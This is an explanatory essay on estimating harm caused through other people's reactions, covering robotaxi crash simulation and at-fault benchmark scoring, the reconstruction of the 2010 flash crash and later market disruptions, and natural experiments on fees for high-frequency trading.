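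Turning a number of conflicts into an expected number of crashes is harder. Older studies used regression, which fits a line through conflict and crash counts from many places. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) instead uses extreme value theory, which earlier research had found to be more accurate. The method relies on time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The researcher finds the lowest time to collision in each conflict, keeps the values below a threshold, fits a curve to their distances from the threshold, and extends the curve to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash.

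In the simplest version of this curve, the chance that a conflict becomes a crash is e^(−u/σ), where u is the threshold and σ is the average amount by which conflicts fall below it. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, 100,000 conflicts should lead to about 5 crashes if σ is 0.15 seconds and about 55 if it is 0.20 seconds. A difference of 0.05 seconds, which could easily be a measurement error, therefore changes the estimate about twelvefold.

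The method also assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a driver who brakes slightly too late, but a driver who is looking at a phone may not brake at all. So a robotaxi that often surprises people mildly could cause more conflicts but fewer crashes than one that surprises them rarely but badly. Conflict counts are probably most useful for comparing two versions of the same software on the same streets, where the ratio of conflicts to crashes is least likely to change.

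### One lane change, simulated twice

Simulators usually start from a recording of real traffic. In log replay, the tested car can drive differently from the car in the recording, but everyone else repeats their recorded movements. In reactive simulation, a model controls the other road users, and they respond to the tested car.

Suppose in the recording a car stayed in its lane at 20 metres per second while a van passed it in the next lane at 25. In the simulation, the tested car instead moves into the van's lane, 15 metres ahead of it. In log replay, the van keeps its recorded speed and hits the car three seconds later. In reactive simulation, a van driver who responds after one second has 10 metres left and needs to brake only gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared. If the van can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, it hits the car only if the driver takes longer than about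 2.7 seconds to respond.

Log replay therefore produces a crash that would almost never happen. It can also miss crashes caused by the van's reaction. If the van brakes and a motorcyclist close behind can't stop, only a reactive simulation could reveal the crash, because in log replay the van never brakes.

Log replay is still useful because it estimates the natural direct effect defined earlier, changing what the tested car does while keeping everyone else's behaviour as it was. A reactive simulation estimates the total effect, and the difference between the two is the part that comes through other people's reactions. In this example, the direct effect is one extra crash and the total effect is usually zero, so the van driver's reaction usually prevents the crash. Both results are needed, because log replay alone would attribute a crash to the tested car, and the reactive result alone would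 not show how much avoiding that crash depended on the van driver.

*NuPlan* (2021) introduced a widely used benchmark that offers both kinds of simulation. Switching from one kind to the other can reverse a ranking. The table shows scores out of 100 on nuPlan's set of hard scenarios for a recorded human drive and for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner (software that chooses a car's path). The figures come from *PlanAgent* (2024) and *nuPlan-R* (2025).

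| Other road users | Human drive | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 86 | 65 |
| Simple reactive model | 69 | 75 |
| Learned reactive model | 86 | 67 |

The human drives identically in all three rows but scores 17 points lower when the simple model controls the traffic. This model, the Intelligent Driver Model, makes cars follow their lane and keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. In one scene in *nuPlan-R*, a car controlled by it forces its way through a junction, ignoring the tested car, whereas a car controlled by the learned model yields. The learned model looks more realistic, but it may also inflate the human's score, because a model that imitates recorded traffic will fit best with the drive in the recording.

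### Collisions that cost no points

Simulated traffic often hits the tested car for no good reason, so benchmarks need a rule for which collisions to count. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) sets out nuPlan's rule. A planner is at fault if its car hits a stopped road user, hits something in front of it, or hits a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle hits its car from behind or while the car is stationary. An at-fault collision with a person or vehicle reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero. One at-fault collision with an object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score, and more than one reduces it to zero. Collisions that are not the planner's fault do not affect the score.

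In log replay this is sensible, since the van in the lane-change example would drive into the tested car whatever happened. *CaRL* (2025) notes that replayed traffic can hit even a stationary car. This reasoning is much weaker in reactive simulation, where the cars behind can brake. If they still run into the tested car more often than into others, its driving may well be the cause.

Koopman's hypothetical robotaxi, which brakes so hard that people keep running into it, could do well under this rule. It would lose points for comfort, which has a weight of only 2 out of 16 in the part of the score that *CaRL* describes, so even the roughest braking would lose it at most an eighth of that part.

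BehaviorBench, a newer benchmark introduced by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, keeps at-fault scoring although it tests planners mainly against reactive traffic. It ends a run when the tested car collides with anything, and gives no points unless the car has reached its goal. A car hit from behind on the way would therefore score zero because it didn't arrive, not because of the collision. A crash between two other vehicles doesn't lower the tested car's score, even if the tested car provoked it, and the simulator removes vehicles that crash. Pedestrians and cyclists only replay their recorded movements, so a simulated pedestrian can't jump out of the way and get hurt.

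A simulated car can learn to cause crashes for which a fault rule blames another vehicle. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to make an automated car crash, in order to find the automated car's weaknesses. They rewarded the simulated car when the automated car hit any vehicle and was to blame under a set of rules for responsible driving, and penalised it when the other vehicle was to blame. The automated car, which had been safe in ordinary simulated traffic, then crashed many times. Developers who train a planner on an at-fault score neither reward nor penalise it for causing crashes like these.

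The simplest remedy is to report both the at-fault score and a count of every collision in the simulation, including those between other road users. The simulator already tracks every road user's position, so adding the count would take little extra work.

### Waymo's simulated takeovers

In 2020, Waymo published an early attempt to simulate what would have happened if a person had not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area in 2019, with a trained operator behind the wheel who could take over at any time. For each takeover, they estimated the result in steps:

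1. Run the software that the car was using that day, and simulate where the car would have gone without the takeover.
2. Check whether its path overlaps with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and check again.

An example from Schwall and colleagues shows why the third step matters. A Waymo starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to brake. Without the takeover, the Waymo would have slowed much more. If the car behind kept to its recorded path, it would hit the Waymo, although a real driver would probably have braked.

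More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts. There were also 18 real contacts, including one during a further 65,000 miles driven with no operator. Fourteen of the real contacts were rear-end collisions, but only two of the simulated ones were, and in one of those two the Waymo hit the other car.

Part of this difference is expected, because an operator can do little to stop someone from running into a stationary car. But the model of human drivers may also have contributed. For simplicity, it gave one fixed response to each situation, which leaves out the unusually slow responses involved in most rear-end crashes. In the lane-change example, 1,000 lane changes lead to no crashes if every simulated van driver responds after one second, but to 10 crashes if 1% of drivers take longer than 2.7 seconds.

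The method also detected only contact with the Waymo, so it would have missed the injury if a following driver had swerved around the Waymo and hit a cyclist. Waymo has now driven so many miles without an operator that its real crash record has largely replaced these estimates, but developers still need simulation to test software before release.

### Modelling how people brake and swerve

Newer models are designed to reproduce more of what people do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, simulates a driver who notices danger from how fast another vehicle grows in the field of view. The driver at first expects others to obey the rules of the road. Surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver expects and wants, and once it passes a threshold, the driver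 makes a new plan. The response time therefore depends on the situation rather than being fixed in advance.

The model also determines whether the simulated driver only brakes or also swerves. When the car ahead brakes hard, a driver travelling at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds typically just brakes. At 25 metres per second with a gap of one second, the driver brakes and steers towards the opposite lane.

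Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. With the same settings, it also closely matched how people in a driving simulator responded to a car that pulled out in front of them. This is good evidence that the model doesn't just fit the data used to tune it. But each test involves only two vehicles, and the other vehicle doesn't react to the driver, so it is still unknown how well the model predicts a swerving driver's response to a cyclist.

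Models also have to predict rare behaviour accurately. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared real acceleration with a neural network's predictions and counted how often the two differed by more than five times the predicted standard deviation. On average across the datasets, this happened about 71,000 times as often as predicted by the normal curve that many simulators assume. The paper proposes a curve with a much longer tail, under which the chance of exceeding a limit σ is (1 + σ/a)^(1/k), where a is positive and k is negative. This curve predicted the extremes to within about 12% on average, and simulations based on it gave realistic crash rates without later correction.

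The figure of 71,000 probably overstates how often drivers react in extreme ways. If the comparison was with a standard normal curve, the figure implies that about 4% of observations were beyond the limit, which is the mathematical maximum when the standard deviations are right. So the network was probably too confident on some datasets. Even so, a simulator that makes extreme reactions thousands of times too rare will miss most of the harm they cause.

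Distelzweig and colleagues tested the same planners on 1,000 difficult scenarios against several kinds of simulated traffic and found that a planner's score can depend heavily on the traffic model. PDM-Closed scored 34 out of 100 among aggressive drivers and 17 among cautious ones, perhaps because cautious drivers got in its way and kept it from reaching its goal. A planner trained against copies of itself scored 60 among similarly trained drivers, 47 among cars using the Intelligent Driver Model, and 39 in log replay. A single simulated score is therefore weak evidence of how a planner would affect real traffic. Scores from simulations with quick, slow, calm and aggressive drivers would be more informative.

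### A measure from aviation

Aircraft engineers have a measure that separates the danger a system fails to prevent from the danger it creates. They simulate many encounters between two aircraft, with and without a collision-avoidance system, and count near mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and gives a less than 10% chance that one is a collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

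*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) splits the risk ratio into an unresolved part, for near-collisions that happen with or without the avoidance manoeuvre, and an induced part, for those that happen only with it. If 100 near-collisions happen without a system, and with it 12 of these still happen and 3 new ones appear, the risk ratio is 0.15, of which 0.12 is unresolved and 0.03 induced. A system with 5 unresolved and 10 induced near-collisions would have the same ratio but would endanger many more aircraft that would otherwise have been safe.

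Aviation authorities rely on such simulations to make decisions. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) cites a target ratio of 0.18 for small drones that encounter aircraft broadcasting their position, and gives separate results for encounters where one aircraft has the system and where both do. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the newer system ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions in simulation than the one it was designed to replace. Engineers also count unnecessary alerts, because pilots who get too many may stop trusting the system.

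The same measure could work for driving, with some changes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, hard braking led to 10.8 crashes per 1,000 sightings and gentle braking to 4.92, a risk ratio of about 2.2. The induced part would be between 1.2 and 2.2, depending on how many of the crashes under gentle braking would also have happened under hard braking. A simulator can determine that number by giving each driver the same alertness and reflexes in both runs, though nobody could check that pairing against real drivers.

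A near mid-air collision involves the two aircraft in the encounter, but a crash on the road may harm a third person. A driving version of the aviation measure would therefore have to count every nearby crash, including those that don't involve the tested car. It would also have to separate new crashes the car causes directly from those it causes through someone's reaction, because aviation's induced part includes both. Running the car's new behaviour in log replay as well would help separate them.

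The comparison is also less obvious for a robotaxi than for an aircraft, which can fly without its collision-avoidance system, because a robotaxi can't drive without its software. The measure would suit automatic emergency braking well, since a car can drive without it. A robotaxi's developer could compare each new version of the software with the previous one, and a regulator could ask the developer to report induced crashes separately, under both fast and slow models of human response, before the new version goes on the road.

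## Market crashes reconstructed from trading records

Exchanges record every trade, usually with the accounts on both sides, so investigators can reconstruct a market crash in far more detail than a collision behind a robotaxi. Many of the traders that react are also programs, which may respond within a fraction of a second. The best-studied case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

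### What happened on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5% by mid-afternoon. The two US market regulators, the CFTC (for futures) and the SEC (for shares), published a joint reconstruction that autumn, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, a study published in 2017, quote at length. In Eastern time, the main steps were:

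1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for the shares it owns. The program aims to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly but hold very little, buy some of these contracts. So do longer-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs sell matching shares at the same time, which carries the pressure into the stock market.
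3. Within minutes, the high-frequency traders resell what they bought and trade more with one another. Volume rises, so the program sells faster.
4. Buyers disappear. By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
5. The next trade would move the price by more than 6 points, so the exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter and cancel orders.
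6. Trading resumes at 2:45:33. The price steadies, then climbs, and by 3:08 it is nearly back where it started.

The E-mini fell by about 6.4% in under 14 minutes, from 1,127.75 to 1,056. Some individual shares fell much further. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) repeats the example of Accenture, which traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

The price chart is a poor measure of the harm because hundreds of billions of dollars of market value disappeared and then returned. Investors who held their shares throughout lost nothing from the crash itself. People who sold while prices were down lost money, and those who bought from them gained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from ordinary investors, some of whom had left standing orders to sell if the price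 dropped. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at those extreme prices, but they did not cancel sales made at half the earlier price.

### The feedback from volume to selling speed

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), reporting on the regulators' findings, highlighted that the program fed more orders into the market as volume rose. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post, quotes the regulators' explanation of why this was dangerous. In volatile times, high volume doesn't reliably mean there are plenty of willing buyers, because the same contracts may be changing hands repeatedly.

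Suppose, with invented numbers, that other trading is 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells adds c contracts to that minute's volume, counting the sale itself and any reselling. The program's sales then settle at 1,800/(1 − 0.09c) contracts a minute. If nobody resells, c is 1 and the program sells about 1,980 a minute. If c is 5, it sells about 3,270. If c is above about 11, its sales keep growing every minute instead of settling.

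The trading records don't give c, because they don't show why anyone traded. They do show a great deal of reselling near the end. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier draft of the 2017 study, reports that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the last 15 seconds or so before the pause. That was about 49% of all trading, yet their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts. The draft calls this a "hot potato" effect.

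### Sorting 15,000 accounts by behaviour

Both versions of the study use audit-trail data. For each E-mini trade, the exchange's records show the price, quantity, time to the second, buyer's and seller's accounts, and which side traded against an order that was already waiting. The records don't identify what kind of trader owns each account, so Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun had to infer this from the account's trading.

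In the 2017 version, an account counts as an intermediary if it met three conditions over the three days before the crash:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one or more of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of what it had traded.
- Its position during the day typically strayed from the closing one by no more than 0.5% of what it had traded.

The researchers labelled the 16 intermediaries with the most trades "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". Each account kept its label on 6 May however it behaved, so a firm that panicked and changed its habits during the crash stayed in the group whose habits the researchers wanted to test. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the looser ones in the 2011 draft also produced 16 high-frequency accounts.

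Those 16 accounts accounted for 34% of trading before the crash and 29% on the day. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. A sale of 75,000 contracts was far too large for either group to absorb.

To test whether the fast traders changed their conduct, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how the group's position moved with the price each second:

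Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, Δy is its change over one second, and Δp is the price change, measured in steps of 0.25 points. The coefficients φ and δ describe how the group adjusts its holdings regardless of price, the βs describe how it trades after price moves, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the equation doesn't explain.

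The 2011 draft estimates that on the three earlier days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 contracts in the same second as a one-step price rise, while the slower intermediaries sold about 14. High-frequency traders got rid of half their holdings in just over two minutes.

For the 2017 version, the researchers let every coefficient take different values during the price fall and the recovery. During the fall, only one of the high-frequency traders' coefficients changed significantly, and a joint test showed no significant change in their pattern. The market makers' pattern changed in both phases.

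This does not prove that the high-frequency traders behaved as usual. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and prices were so erratic that the test could easily have missed a moderate change. The 2011 draft contains some signs of such a change. Its estimate of 32 contracts per price step drops to about 11 over the whole of 6 May. On normal days, the high-frequency traders' waiting orders mostly bought as prices fell and sold as they rose, but this relationship reversed during the crash. The four researchers still judged that these traders had not altered their behaviour significantly.

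### Usual behaviour in an unusual market

The study's conclusions appear to shift between versions. The 2011 version said that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling worsened the volatility. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* said these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. The 2017 paper emphasises that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell, and it presents the comparison of positions and prices "without making causal inferences".

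These statements are compatible, and the 2011 draft already made both the first and the last of them. Suppose a trader always buys up to 3,000 contracts and resells them within two minutes. On an ordinary day, there are plenty of buyers and the price barely moves. On 6 May, the trader follows the same rule but sells alongside a program that is already using up the last buyers, so the trader's sales do much more damage.

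Something like this seems to have happened shortly before the pause, when high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell significantly further. The 2017 paper also shows that these traders were normally quick to trade. On the three earlier days, they accounted for about 34% of the aggressive purchases at the lowest asking price, but about 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that price rose. According to the 2014 version, this habit slightly speeds up price changes in calm markets without pushing prices in one direction. When many people are selling and few are buying, it can make a fall steeper.

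Whether the fast traders made the crash worse depends on what their trading is compared with. They probably added little or nothing to the fall compared with their usual conduct, but they probably did add to it compared with holding their contracts for another ten minutes. The 2011 draft argues that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash unless they had changed their strategies dramatically. But that argument leaves out the volume they generated, which the selling program responded to. If the 16 accounts had stayed out all day and nobody had replaced them, the program would have had at least 29% less volume to respond to. The market would also have lost some of its first buyers, so it isn't obvious that the crash would have been milder.

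The 2017 finding, if anything, strengthens the case that the selling program contributed to the crash. If the fast traders reacted in their usual way, anyone selling 75,000 contracts could expect that reaction, and it belongs in the total effect of selling them so quickly. The fast traders' behavior would explain more of the crash if they had suddenly acted in a way they never had before.

### Rival explanations

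The regulators put the fund's program at the start of the sequence but didn't blame it for the whole crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit", since the markets had been unsettled all day and buyers were already hard to find.

CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the fund and its own market. According to DealBook, a financial news service, CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash, cleared high-frequency trading of blame. After the regulators' report came out, CME Group (2010) argued that the fund's orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group said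 its automatic pause had let traders supply the missing orders, which led to the recovery. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

CME Group earns fees from trading and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but nobody seems to dispute the figures. They are weaker evidence than CME Group suggests, because a small share of sales is what one would expect if most of the damage came through other people's reactions. The 5% also fits the program's design, which was to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. When volume is rising, the program's share of current volume drops below 9%, and if volume doubles in a minute, its share is only 4.5%.

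The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when trading paused, and it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. So heavy selling by this program could make prices fall only when there were also too few buyers. There were enough buyers during the recovery, when long-term sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts net and long-term buyers bought about as many.

Others thought the regulators were wrong to blame the fund's program. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes Eric Hunsader of Nanex, a market data firm, calling it a red herring. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, only offers that others could accept. Trading records can settle a dispute like this. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had access to the fund's own data, found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade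 at once at the best available price.

The audit trail covers only completed trades, but Aldrich and colleagues examined every E-mini order in the ten best price levels on each side, millisecond by millisecond. They agree with the regulators and doubt that fake orders by the London trader Navinder Sarao caused the crash, as US prosecutors alleged in 2015. In their simulation, a large sell order in a stressed market can produce a flash crash without any news, and the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up orders to slower investors. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

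They also found a possible cause that nobody had suspected. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, began arriving late around when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label these reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices, and returned once they knew which ones were old. The delays may instead have been a result of frantic trading. The labels appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so the timing alone can't establish whether the labels or the pause ended the crash, or whether both were necessary.

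In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) emphasise arbitrage between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller to buyers in other markets by buying in the seller's market and reselling elsewhere (Menkveld, 2017). If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. According to an account of the research for INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash, and the shares whose prices stopped matching first also crashed first.

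Here the harm comes from others' failure to react. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and it does not fit perfectly with the audit trail. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who bought most of the excess E-minis during the fall were probably arbitrageurs, at least in part, so the links between markets may have weakened without breaking completely. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that such a crash can be extremely costly for the large seller, which is an unexpected victim.

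Most of these accounts concern different steps in the same chain of events, so several can be right. The fund's program probably started the fall, in a market unusually short of buyers, and the fast traders and the broken links probably made it deeper. The records are better evidence for how the fall started than for what deepened it.

### A bond rally and a typing error

On 15 October 2014, something similar happened in US government bonds, but prices jumped instead of falling. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, without any obvious news. Staff from five US agencies published a reconstruction in 2015. They found no single cause and nothing equivalent to the mutual fund's order. They did find that high-speed trading firms kept quoting prices but for smaller amounts, while banks widened the gap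 between their buying and selling prices.

This is hard to compare directly with 2010. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, who had sorted traders by behaviour, the 2014 investigators sorted them by the type of firm that owned the account. A bank with a very fast trading desk could fall into different groups under the two methods. The records were also divided between markets. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* points out that no regulator could see most Treasury trading in both bonds and futures, although CME Group had gained that view by buying a trading company in 2018. Chains of reactions from one market to the other are therefore difficult to trace.

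The European flash crash of 2 May 2022 had a much clearer beginning. A trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and entered that number in the wrong field, which created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day, and the program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices fell for a few minutes, and Stockholm's main index was down nearly 8% at its lowest.

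Such cases usually offer no obvious alternative action to compare with what happened, but in the 2022 crash the trader's intention provides one. Without the error, the sale would have been about one twenty-fourth of its actual size and would probably have gone unnoticed. However, the British regulators who published the reconstruction concentrated on the bank's mistakes and controls, and said much less about who else sold and why. The 2022 record is therefore strong on the first action and weak on the reactions, while the 2014 record is the reverse. The 2010 crash remains the best guide because investigators had good evidence on both.

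### Trading on false news

Traders also react to information, and sometimes the information is false. Three well-known cases differ greatly in size:

| Date | False report | Price move | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | Explosions at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account | Dow Jones index down about 1% | A few minutes |
| 22 May 2023 | An image, apparently made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon | Dow Jones index down about 0.25% | Four minutes to fall, three to recover |
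| 7 April 2025 | The US president was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs | S&P 500 up 3.4% on the previous close, after being down as much as 4.7% earlier that morning | Less than an hour |

The Pentagon image is the clearest example involving AI, but its price move was also the smallest. The index often moves by a quarter of one per cent without any news, so the main reason to blame the image is that prices fell as it spread and recovered as people realised it was fake. The image plausibly contributed to the fall, but the price chart alone can't show how much.

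The effect in 2025 was clear, although the table overstates it because prices had already begun to recover from their low. The false headline spread through social media accounts and then news organisations, and shares fell back after the White House denied it. Two days later the president announced an actual 90-day pause, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5%. The harm depended partly on how people reacted to the correction, because those who bought on the false headline lost money if they sold after the denial but soon made a profit if they held their shares.

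It is usually unclear how much of such a move comes from programs that read headlines, how much from people, and how much from programs that only follow the falling price. Audit-trail data could help, since no person can read a post and place an order within a few milliseconds. Nobody seems to have published an account-by-account reconstruction of any of these three cases.

### The crash without the first order

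Even the best trading records omit information an investigator would want. The audit trail for 2010 leaves out orders that never led to a trade, so it can't show a buyer withdrawing. Aldrich and colleagues had the orders, but not the code of the programs that placed them. Researchers can also lose access to the records. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate what high-frequency traders cost the market makers, but the CFTC had closed its data to academics after their first results came out.

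The larger gap is that the records don't show what would have happened if the fund had sold differently. According to the 2011 draft, the same fund had made another sale of at least this size within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the speed of the sale mattered more than its size, but the earlier sale took place on a different day, and one comparison can't separate the effect of the selling method from the effect of market conditions.

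During the fall, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Subtracting the fund's 35,000 contracts leaves sales of roughly 45,000, so there would have been no excess for anyone else to absorb.

But this calculation, like log replay in a driving simulator, assumes that everyone else would have acted the same way without the fund's orders. Some of the other sellers sold only because the price was falling, and some of the buyers bought only because it had become so low. Removing the fund's orders would have changed the amounts these sellers and buyers traded, but the trading records don't show by how much.

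## Natural experiments and simulations of trading and pricing algorithms

If a rule change or an accident alters what some algorithms do in one market but not in a similar one, researchers can sometimes estimate how other traders would have behaved without an algorithm. The similar market is the comparison group, since any changes there would presumably have happened in the affected market anyway.

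Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new rule slows trading programs in one country, and investors' costs there rise from 10 to 13 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the amount traded. If costs in a neighbouring country rise from 10 to 11 over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the rule is 3 minus 1, or 2 basis points. This estimate is right only if costs would have risen equally in both countries without the rule, and if the slowed programs don't move to the neighbouring country, which would be interference.

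A software fault can be as useful as a rule change as a natural experiment, because its timing is unrelated to where prices were heading. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) studied a trading glitch at a high-frequency market-making firm. Stocks in which the firm mistakenly built up large positions moved by about 4% and became much more expensive for others to trade. Other traders probably couldn't tell the mistaken orders from orders based on real news.

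### Canada's message fee

On 1 April 2012, the Canadian regulator IIROC began charging for messages as well as trades. Every new, changed or cancelled order now cost about $0.00022. The fee fell mainly on high-frequency market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same shares and keep adjusting both prices as news arrives. The number of messages dropped by about 30% from March to April, according to Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*

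Malinova and colleagues compared trading in 248 companies before and after the change, allowing for differences between companies and for daily volatility in the US market. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widened by 9%. Institutions paid more when they traded immediately, but private investors did not pay significantly more. In a later version, they put the rise in spreads at 13% and found that private investors paid 9% more. The cost of institutional trades that used immediate orders rose by almost 29%.

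The 2013 draft had no comparison group of unaffected shares, so the effect of anything else that happened in April could be mistaken for an effect of the fee. The researchers knew of no other event that could explain the drop in messages, and US message traffic didn't fall noticeably at the same time.

Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, studied the same fee using about 1.2 million institutional orders of at least $100,000. They split the cost of an order into a fixed part, roughly the spread, and a part that grows with the order's size because a big order pushes the price. After the fee, the fixed part rose by 3.0 basis points and the growing part fell by 14.5%. Their estimates imply these changes:

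| Size of order | Change in cost (basis points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +3.0 | +$30 |
| $720,000 (the average) | +1.1 | +$77 |
| $2.1 million | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million | −1.5 | −$1,500 |

Only 7% of the orders were above the break-even size of $2.1 million, but they made up about 45% of the institutional volume.

Large orders probably became cheaper because the fee made it more expensive for fast traders to react to them. When a fund buys many shares over several hours, fast traders can infer this from the pattern of trades and start buying too, which raises the price the fund pays for the rest. Korajczyk and Murphy found that these traders normally reversed 21.6% of a moderate position within 15 minutes, but 32.4% when an institution was in the middle of a large trade. The fund's buying program therefore harms the fund's own investors through the reactions of other traders.

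If this explanation is right, the fee should have helped most the funds that fast traders had most to gain from following. Korajczyk and Murphy therefore sorted institutions by how profitable their past trades had been. The part of the cost that grows with size fell by 27.5% for the most successful third and by 10.1% for the middle third, and did not change significantly for the least successful third. A general change in the market that April would probably have affected all three groups alike, so the less successful institutions serve as a rough comparison group.

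Fast trading therefore seems to have made small orders cheaper and large, well-informed ones more expensive. Some of the extra cost to a well-informed fund is a gain for whoever trades against it, so not all of that cost is a loss to investors as a whole.

### Similar fees in other countries

One day after Canada's fee began, the Italian stock exchange introduced a penalty for sending too many orders per trade. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared Italian shares with shares elsewhere in Europe. The number of shares on offer near the best price fell sharply for the largest Italian companies, and trades in Italian shares generally moved prices more, although spreads did not change. The comparison shares did not deteriorate in this way. Trading conditions also worsened across all the venues for Italian shares combined, so the missing orders had not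 just moved to a rival exchange.

The Italian penalty seems to have had no meaningful effect on liquidity when the comparison is with German companies, so the choice of comparison group matters. Results also differ between countries. In Oslo, traders sent fewer orders per trade after a similar fee, but spreads, depth and volatility hardly changed. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (*Throttling hyperactive robots*) attribute this to the fee's design. India introduced such a fee twice, and Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (*When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*) found that trading conditions improved when it applied to all traders. These fees discourage useful price updates as well as excessive ones, so a study of one can't show whether fast trading in general does more harm than good.

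### Races that last a few microseconds

When the price of a US share index changes in Chicago, offers to trade related shares in London are briefly out of date. The traders who made those offers rush to cancel them before other traders can accept them. Ordinary exchange data record only the winning attempt. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts, from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015.

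They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, on the same side of the market and at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. A typical large company's shares had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

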